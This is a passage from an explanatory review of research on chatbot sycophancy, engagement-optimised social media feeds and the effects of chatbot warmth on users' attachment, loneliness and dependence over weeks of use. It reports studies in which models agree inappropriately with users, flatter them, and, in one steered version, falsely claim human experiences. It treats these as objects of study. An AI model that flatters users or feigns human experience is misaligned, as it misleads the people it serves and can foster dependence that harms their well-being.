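Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement when the model should correct, question or resist the user. An AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92% of the time, assessed whether each reply had agreed inappropriately. The rates ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, so by 2026 sycophancy varied widely between models. Because the messages were difficult, rates in ordinary conversations would be lower.

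Models also agreed inappropriately more often when the message suggested that the user wasn't open to disagreement (34.2% of the time on average) than when the user seemed very open to it (14.0%). Giving the models a paragraph about the user raised the overall rate by 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have been adjusting to what the particular user would like to hear. This matters for assistants that remember their users, although the profiles were synthetic and tidier than a real assistant's memory. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

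Reducing sycophancy can cause the opposite fault. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

### When warmth is what a user needs

Some people use chatbots for support because they feel that other people judge them. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support. One said she felt "no shame or judgment" with the chatbot, but couldn't help feeling judged by people even when they weren't judging her. Others couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. Some participants also worried that the chatbot heard only their side and agreed with it. The study can't show how common either experience is, because it had so few participants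 and all of them were regular users.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish supporting a person from endorsing what they believe or plan to do. An assistant can tell Dana that the quarrel sounds painful without telling her that her sister started it. Training models to do this is harder. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Vecchione and colleagues, found that training models to be warm also made them more sycophantic, especially towards users who disclosed that they were vulnerable. But Cheng and colleagues used both warm and neutral versions of critical replies, so a single reply can be both warm and critical.

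GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and better at recognising users in distress, but some of the users who protested under #keep4o found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

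Letting people choose a personality has some merit, since no single default can suit everyone. People also make this choice when they aren't waiting to hear whether they were right, so it may be closer to a considered preference than a thumbs-up is. But someone can choose "friendly" because they want a kind tone or because they want to avoid criticism, and the setting doesn't show which.

### A factual error, a business plan and a bereavement

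Sycophancy is easiest to identify when the user has made a factual error. If a student writes, "I believe the answer is 42," and the answer is 56, a reply that agrees is wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which statements like this led models from seven families to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. The student may well give the agreeing reply a thumbs-up because she doesn't yet know it is wrong. Her rating would be much more informative if she gave it after her teacher had marked the work.

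A business plan may have no correct answer to check advice against. Suppose a man wants to put $30,000 of savings into a café and asks an assistant for its opinion. Praise will probably please him that evening, but the most useful reply might be to ask how many coffees he must sell each day to cover the rent. He could reasonably rate that reply lower than praise and still be grateful for it a year later. But an assistant that discourages every plan would also fail him, because some cafés succeed. If he has already signed the lease and asks for help with the opening night, a lecture on failure rates won't help him.

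Grief shows why agreement alone is a poor definition of sycophancy. A widow writes, "I should have made him see a doctor sooner." Agreeing with her would be cruel. If there were no warning signs, it would also be false, and telling her that she couldn't have known would contradict her but be kind and accurate. If there were warning signs, the assistant could still say that they are far easier to recognise in hindsight. She may only want to talk about him that night, in which case a warm reply that corrects nothing is the right one. Her thumbs-up would be a good guide to whether it had comforted her. If she adds that she plans to sell the house this week, she still needs warmth, but a reply that praises the plan could earn the same thumbs-up and leave her without a home she wanted to keep.

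## Stated preferences: what users say they want from ranked feeds

A thumbs-up records whether Dana liked one reply. A company could instead ask her what she wants to see more of and compare her answers with what its product gives her. Researchers have mostly made this comparison on social media, where it is easier. A feed picks a few posts from hundreds that already exist, so researchers can work out which posts two ranking rules would show the same person at the same moment, mix them together, and ask about each one without revealing which rule picked it. The reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the person follows, also provides a natural baseline. A chatbot's reply doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and chatbots have no equally obvious unoptimised version to compare against.

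### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the algorithm that ranked posts on Twitter, now called X. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes. In Twitter's randomised tests, people had spent longer on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

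In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these posts, about 20 per person, in random order. For each post, they said how happy, angry, sad or anxious the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered a post political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, and said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how they now felt about each side.

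The table gives the effect of the algorithm's ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Answers to the last question scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. On that scale a standard deviation can't exceed one point, so the overall gain is equivalent to at most six in every hundred posts moving from "indifferent" to "yes". That is very little for a system that predicts each person's reactions. For political posts, the algorithm did worse than showing the newest ones.

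The algorithm's posts were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (both by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). They also made readers slightly happier (by 0.12), so some of the extra emotion was probably welcome. GPT-4's ratings of the same posts were similar, which suggests participants weren't just calling posts angry because they disliked them.

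The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten posts that person had most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping posts by the reader's political opponents and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more posts from their own side. Many posts tie because users have only three possible answers, so the designer's rule for ties can matter as much as the users' answers.

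The third feed could only draw on about 20 posts, and the engagement algorithm had picked roughly half of them, so civil posts from opponents may have been scarce. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every post instead of scrolling past most of them. The audit also measured their preferences at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether they would still want the third feed after using it for a month.

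### Building a whole feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young Americans one minute with a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and counted the posts they engaged with. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, based on how much they would want such content in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but hadn't engaged with reliable sources noticeably more.

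In a follow-up interview, twenty participants aged 19 to 24 each built a news feed from 15 posts. They built it for one of three invented people, such as an 18-year-old who hasn't settled on a party, rather than for themselves. The researchers compared each feed with one that ranked the posts by total engagement on Facebook. They measured similarity by how much the two feeds overlapped in their top post, top two, top three and so on, giving the most weight to the top.

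By this measure, the participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random feeds did. A random feed matches the engagement feed in some places by chance, so participants must have been moving high-engagement posts down or removing them. They mostly put trustworthy sources first. Two of the 20 did the opposite because they imagined working for a company that wanted to keep people on its site.

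The study is a poor guide to how common such a gap is. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap, and they counted a gap whenever someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it no more than one coin. An equal split would give each post 1.25 coins, so one coin is weak evidence of rejection. The engagement feed was also cruder than a real one because it ranked posts by the reactions of Facebook users in general, without personalising the ranking for each reader.

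The participants' feeds mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference needn't create echo chambers, in which people see only views they share. The Twitter audit, however, suggests that ranking this way might create them.

People in the audit said what they wanted to read themselves, while Kim's participants decided what would be good for someone else, and people may prescribe a balance that they would skip in their own feed. Participants in the audit also judged one post at a time, so they had no chance to ask for balance. A conservative could say no to each of five liberal posts and still want some liberals in their feed. Kim and colleagues also chose their 15 posts to cover both sides, so almost any selection would have been fairly mixed, whereas the audit used whatever Twitter had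 supplied that day.

The audit is probably the better guide to what would happen if a platform ranked posts by users' ratings, because its participants rated real posts for their own use. Researchers could test the explanations by asking people to rate posts and then build a feed for themselves from the same posts.

### Quick reactions and slower judgements

People react to most posts within seconds, and Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that this biases the algorithms that learn from those reactions. They say people favour others like themselves more in snap decisions than in careful ones. In a laboratory experiment, participants chose films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested whether they belonged to the participant's own group. The researchers trained one algorithm on hurried choices and another on unhurried ones. The algorithm trained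 on hurried choices ranked recommendations from a participant's own group 2.7 places above the rest, compared with about one place for the other algorithm.

They then audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated friends' posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Among posts with the same rating, those from people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher in the feed. In India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, posts from people of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher. Users rated posts from inside and outside their own group about equally.

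The difference was only one place in a list of 60 posts, but in the American data, own-race posts from the bottom quarter of users' ratings still ranked above other posts from the next quarter up. This reflects how loosely the feed followed users' ratings as much as it reflects the size of the bias.

Facebook's list of suggested friends showed no detectable bias. Agan and colleagues think this is because people choose friends more carefully, and the users they surveyed did report deliberating more over those choices. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems differ in other ways, and because the researchers asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted to see that person.

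On this evidence, ranking by stated preference would reduce favouritism by race and religion, but the Twitter audit found that it could increase favouritism by party. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case giving them time to think wouldn't remove it.

### Changing feeds for weeks or months

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current affairs 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on well-being. Among people who had previously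 used the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

The algorithm also changed whom people followed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who hadn't. Few participants supplied this data, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the finding complicates the Twitter audit, which used the chronological feed to represent people's own choices, because an algorithm may have influenced those choices months earlier.

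In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested feeds that experts had designed to be better for society. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, whose changes included promoting compassionate posts, adding reliable news and showing politicians taking unexpected positions. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

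Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Reordering X's feed couldn't have raised use if X's own ranking had already maximised the time these users spent there, so an engagement algorithm can fail to maximise engagement.

Participants with altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by about 0.04 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes. Making a feed less divisive is evidently a different aim from giving people what they say they want. But the effects were small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, where people do less of their scrolling.

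Very small changes in ranking can affect how much time people spend on a platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a platform where the average user gets about 400 videos a day. The campaign changed at most one recommendation in 400, yet total use rose by about 2% that week and night-time use by nearly 15%. Someone could truthfully say she wanted to watch each video she saw at two in the morning and still wish she had been asleep. Ratings of single items don't capture that kind of regret, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe in their model of impulsive and reflective selves.

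### Objections to asking people

When people say what they want from a feed, they may describe the person they would like to be. A man who asks for documentaries may watch football clips every evening, and a feed of documentaries would bore him. This may explain some of the coins that went to serious journalism in Kim and colleagues' study. But the answers in the Twitter audit weren't especially high-minded, since people readily said they wanted posts attacking their opponents. When Agan and colleagues asked 50 of their participants what the study was about, none mentioned race, so these participants had little reason to hide a preference for friends of their own race.

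There is also some evidence that people watch what they say they want when a feed supplies it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension that adjusts YouTube Shorts to preferences users describe in words. Over ten days, they compared a version that prompted people to reconsider their preferences as they scrolled with one that left them to do so on their own. Videos people wanted made up 49% of the feed and 59% of watch time with prompts, compared with 20% and 21% without them. The prompted group spent about 50% longer on an average wanted video than on an average unwanted one. The study had just 15 participants, so this evidence is only suggestive.

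A second objection is that users' answers depend on how someone asks the question. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people wrote descriptions of a feed they would like on Bluesky, a network that lets users build their own. A chatbot then interviewed half of them, asking what the feed was for and raising cases they hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light humour. The other half revised their descriptions alone, with similar written guidance. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed made after the interview and 29% preferred the one made from their first description. Those who worked alone were almost evenly split between their new and old feeds.

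This can be used to argue for or against relying on stated preferences. People's first answers left out things they cared about, so a company that acts on a one-line survey may give them a feed they don't want. But a better way of asking helped, and people judged the result by looking at actual posts, which brings their answers closer to considered preferences.

Another experiment gives more support to behaviour as a guide to what people want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared writing instructions with making choices as ways of telling an AI one's preferences. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as their written instructions did. Participants also misjudged the two methods and often picked the less accurate one. However, a choice in an experiment differs from a reaction while scrolling. The result shows that people can convey their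 preferences better by choosing than by describing them, so a company could ask users to pick between two feeds.

Behaviour also depends on presentation. Before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of participants used X's algorithmic feed, which was the default. The video campaign changed people's behaviour at night by altering one recommendation in 400. A company that observes its users instead of asking them what they want is still measuring choices that its design influenced.

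The most practical objection is that questions take up people's attention. At five seconds an answer, rating 400 videos a day would take more than half an hour. Settings that people can change whenever they like take less attention, but people forget about them. In the *Compass* experiment, users without prompts refined their preferences an average of 0.14 times each. Users with prompts averaged 11.5 refinements and found the system just as easy to use. A company could also question a few users about a few posts and predict the other answers, as some ranking methods do.

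### What carries over to chat assistants

Someone who asks a chatbot for three quick dinners has said more about what she wants than someone who lingers on a cooking video. Of the findings about feeds, those on political hostility probably apply least to chatbots, because users ask for each answer and a chatbot doesn't normally show them a stranger's angry opinion. But users seldom specify how long or warm a reply should be, how readily the assistant should disagree, or whether it should end by offering more help. Developers settle these things in training, and like social media companies, they must choose between learning from people's reactions and asking them what they want.

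*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses PRISM, the collection of ratings that Kirk and colleagues later followed up. For PRISM, 1,396 people said how much each of seven qualities mattered to them in an AI's responses, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, but they didn't favour responses that scored higher on measurable signs of that quality in the text.

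Specific requests were more informative. People who had told a model to be brief, including in a previous conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had wanted longer replies gave it more. A company would therefore learn more from a user's request to "please keep it short" than from a settings question about whether they value clarity.

This tests stated priorities against momentary approval, not engagement. Kirk and colleagues did compare engagement with people's preferences, but only within a single session. An equivalent of the Twitter audit would show the same person replies from a model tuned for engagement and from one without that tuning, without revealing which was which, and ask some days later which replies they wanted more of.

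People can also be wrong about when they want an AI's help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with writing, just ahead of effort. In their choices, urgency made almost no difference, while effort was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6. A company that relied on their answers might build a feature for tight deadlines when people mainly wanted help with laborious documents. Behaviour is probably the better guide here, because handing over a tedious report is a deliberate choice and the report isn't designed to keep anyone reading.

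## Liking, wanting and well-being over weeks of use

A rating or survey answer records one moment, but Dana has talked to her assistant on hundreds of nights. Over that time, her pleasure in the conversations, which psychologists call liking, may fade while her urge to start another one, which they call wanting, stays the same or grows. Because use depends mainly on wanting, a company can then see steady or rising engagement from people who enjoy its product less each month.

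### How wanting can outlast liking

People usually want what they like. Some of the best evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes comes from studies of rats by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as babies do. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain stopped looking for food and would have starved without help, yet they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, extra dopamine made rats work harder for sugar, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

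Robinson and Berridge based a theory of addiction on the difference between wanting and liking. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive, so a cue such as a familiar street corner sets off a stronger urge, even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. Richard Solomon and John Corbit had proposed another explanation in 1974, in which a strong pleasure triggers an opposing reaction that grows with repetition. As it grows, the pleasure shrinks, the low afterwards deepens, and the person repeats the experience partly to escape the low.

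Many people have picked up a phone out of habit and enjoyed nothing on it, which is a milder version of craving a drug they no longer enjoy. Nobody has shown that chatbots change the brain as drugs do. But if something similar to the phone habit happens with chatbots, people's enjoyment should decline over weeks of use while their attachment holds steady or increases.

### Steering a chatbot towards friendship

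*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and asked them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and half debated government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

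The chatbot was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, in five versions that varied in warmth. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, shared "personal" details and falsely claimed to have had human experiences. The coldest was formal and distant.

The researchers made these versions by steering. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many successive layers before it picks the next word. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one detached, the researchers found a single list of numbers, the steering vector, that makes friendly replies more likely when added at a middle layer. Subtracting it makes them less likely. In symbols,

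steered activations = A + λv

where A stands for the ordinary activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. The five versions used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Written instructions such as "be warm" would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a chat, models with written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved less than a quarter of a point. Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the dose scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like one steered at a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already somewhat warm.

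### What changed over four weeks

The table compares people who had a warm version (a dose above zero) with people who had a cold one (below zero). All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average lead of the warm versions | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | 0.2, not significant | No clear change in the lead |
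| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | Ratings fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | 6.0 | Ratings rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The clearest sign of fading enjoyment is that the warm chatbots' lead in engagingness shrank over 20 sessions. The warm versions lost about three points and the cold ones gained nearly four, so about half of the change came from people growing to like the cold chatbots. A company that compared the two in a single session would have overestimated the warm version's later lead almost threefold. Companies often collect ratings from single conversations, and training on them would reward warmth that users soon value less.

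Engagement ratings, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off.

The evidence on wanting is weaker. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Their scores rose by about two points a week on average, but most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good. Someone whose attachment hadn't changed could reasonably have given a higher score that week. Sadness at parting is also only a stand-in for the urge to return, which the researchers couldn't observe directly because they were paying people to come back.

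The study included one test of behaviour. At the end, participants could leave immediately or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had spoken to the chatbot only once. But people with warm versions were no more likely to say goodbye, on average, than people with cold ones. Some participants may have said goodbye only out of politeness.

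The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health, a score combining standard questions about depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Any effect on loneliness and social connection was also too small to detect. People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Both groups used a chatbot, so these results are little evidence of how either would have fared without AI.

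The topic mattered slightly more than the warmth. People who discussed personal matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy, although they had found their conversations more engaging at first. Compared with the people who had only one conversation, the policy group finished better off and the personal group about the same, so talking about feelings may have failed to help rather than done harm. But the researchers ran the two studies separately and didn't randomly assign people between them, so the groups may have differed from the start.

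### Who wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues fitted trends to each participant's liking and wanting ratings and grouped people by whether each trend rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency.

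For every 23 people who used a warm version, about one more fell into this last group than would have with a cold version. Combined with the published odds ratio, this implies that the group included roughly 25% of people with a warm version and 21% of people with a cold one. The difference was larger, at one extra case for every 11 people, between those who discussed personal matters with a warm version and those who debated policy with a cold one.

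The 23% does not measure how many people became dependent, because even the slightest trend counted as up or down. A person could be counted for enjoying the chats slightly less and feeling slightly sadder in the last week. These problems affect the warm and cold groups alike, so the difference between them is more informative than the total. That difference was small, and the evidence for it was only moderately strong (p = 0.025, one-sided).

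The warm versions were also more sycophantic in the researchers' tests, so flattery may explain part of the apparent effect of friendliness. Talking for five to ten minutes on an assigned topic is also not much like a relationship. Dana chooses when to talk, what about and for how long, which could make her more attached than a participant doing a daily task. Llama-3.1 is far weaker than current models, too. People might get bored of a better conversationalist more slowly and so like it for longer, or they might become more attached to it.

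### Relief after a conversation

Kirk and colleagues' results seem to conflict with research showing that AI companions reduce loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell from 34 to 27 on a 100-point scale among people who talked to the chatbot, and from 38 to 31 among those who talked to a stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. Each of these four groups was small, with 37 to 58 people.

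In a longer trial, participants talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a comparison group only answered the loneliness questions. Each conversation reduced loneliness by about six points on average. But over the week, loneliness fell at least as fast in the comparison group as in the chatbot group. The trial is therefore good evidence that a chat relieves loneliness straight afterwards, but little evidence that a week of chats leaves people less lonely the next morning. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, compared with 14%), and those who disliked the conversations had the most reason to leave.

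*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison, with another pleasant daily activity. In its trial, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companions are unusually addictive for everyone.

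These trials are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' results. A conversation can improve someone's mood that evening without changing how lonely they are a month later, and people who felt better right after talking to a warm version were no healthier than the rest at the end of the four weeks.

### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT studies

Two linked studies by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined people who use ChatGPT the most. In the first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice).

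People who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, spent less time with others and were more emotionally dependent on the AI, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because the researchers didn't assign how long people talked. Someone who lost a job or broke up with a partner that month might well have both talked to ChatGPT for longer and felt lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the fall.

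The comparison between voice and text has a similar problem. For a given amount of use, people whose chatbot had a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the expressive voice also led people to spend longer with the chatbot, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time removes any effect a voice has through longer use, which is the effect critics of engaging voices would worry about.

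The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to analyse over 3 million real conversations. It compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with other voice users chosen at random. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

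Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a short survey. Most heavy users and most other users didn't regard ChatGPT as a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. Heavy users were also slightly more likely to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although many people used voice mode on their phones.

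The second study suggests why average effects can mislead. If a chatbot harmed one user in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, a trial of 1,000 people would include about ten who were harmed, too few to move the average much. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial mostly reported little dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. A trial like that can rule out a large effect on typical users but could miss a serious effect on a few.

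### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI assistants away from people, whereas the trials above gave people a chatbot. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

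Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks. This group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working didn't change measurably.

Few of these people had been using AI for companionship. Of the participants, 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical help from AI replaces small contacts with other people. Without ChatGPT, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. About 8% of those who described how their social lives had changed mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42% reported little or no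 change.

If this explanation is right, it accounts for much of the apparent conflict with the companion trials. Someone alone at midnight would feel better for talking to a chatbot, while someone who asks it twenty practical questions a day would have fewer reasons to talk to other people. The short trials often compared using the chatbot with doing nothing or filling in a survey, whereas Zhao and colleagues' trial compared it with ordinary life, which includes contact with other people.

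The effect was small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected to. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% versus 14%). All participants were also willing to stop for $40 a week. Based on the curve the Stanford researchers fitted to their survey of AI users, about a quarter of users would refuse that amount. These people may get the most from AI or be the most dependent on it, and the trial can't show how a break would affect them.

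How much people had used AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell, but people with older accounts improved more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. Most other trials would miss such a change because they last a month or less.

### A year of companionship

Most longer studies have not been able to assign use at random. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who used it most intensively at the end had lower well-being. Heavy users also spent less time with other people, which accounted for most of the link between use and well-being.

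This could mean that heavy users withdrew from people, or that they turned to the app because they had fewer people to see. The researchers can't tell which, because they measured companion use, time with others and well-being together at the second survey. The associations were also small, and almost two-thirds of the original users didn't answer again.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed over 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year, which gave them a better chance of telling whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, only the reverse held, with people who felt disconnected later using chatbots more.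 The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore firmer than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely, though both could be true and reinforce each other.

A chatbot that always agrees could also make human company less attractive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested this by giving people sycophantic, neutral or challenging advice every other day for three weeks. Another group got no advice.

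### When use becomes a problem

A person can want something more than they like it without being addicted to it. Psychologists who study gaming and social media often look for six signs of addiction that Mark Griffiths described. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood, takes more and more use to have the same effect (tolerance), causes distress when it stops (withdrawal), conflicts with the rest of their life, and draws them back after they try to quit (relapse). Frequent use alone meets none of these criteria.

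In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) define problematic use as use that a person finds hard to control and interferes with other parts of life. In 2025 they questioned 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment with AI a year before. Scores for problematic use were low, averaging 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

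People who were more motivated to use AI in 2024, for any purpose, had more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, and 52% of the link between wanting to escape from problems and problematic use. How often people used AI accounted for about a fifth of each link. Why people used AI therefore seems to matter more than how often they used it, although frequent users also had somewhat higher scores for problematic use.

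The wording of the questions may explain some of this result. The original questionnaire includes a question on whether people turn to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which overlaps with using AI to manage feelings. Suh and colleagues also left out two of its questions, on distress without access and failed attempts to cut down, which are among the clearest signs of losing control, because similar questions appeared elsewhere in the survey. They measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't show which came first.

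In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent on them, and 74 said they did. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, and were more likely to say their use had increased a lot. Session length didn't clearly differ between the two groups, so a company or parent watching only for very long conversations would miss many of the people who felt dependent.

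Most of the people who felt dependent on AI disagreed with the statements on existing dependence questionnaires, such as one about being unable to bear losing access. Instead, they described dependence as asking AI first about everything and handing over their studying and decisions to it. One programmer wrote that their coding skills had begun "to atrophy" after they shifted from writing code to reviewing it.

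The two studies looked at different problems, which helps to explain why frequency matters more in Milton and colleagues' study than in Suh and colleagues'. Suh and colleagues measured trouble controlling use, which goes with turning to AI for comfort. Milton and colleagues' participants mostly described a loss of independence, which naturally goes with asking for help many times a day.

### Accounts of addiction, and a warning

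Some cases are more severe. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. They found three patterns: escaping into role play, relying on a chatbot as a companion, and being unable to stop asking it questions. The third pattern shows that people can struggle to stop using a chatbot even when it doesn't pretend to be a friend.

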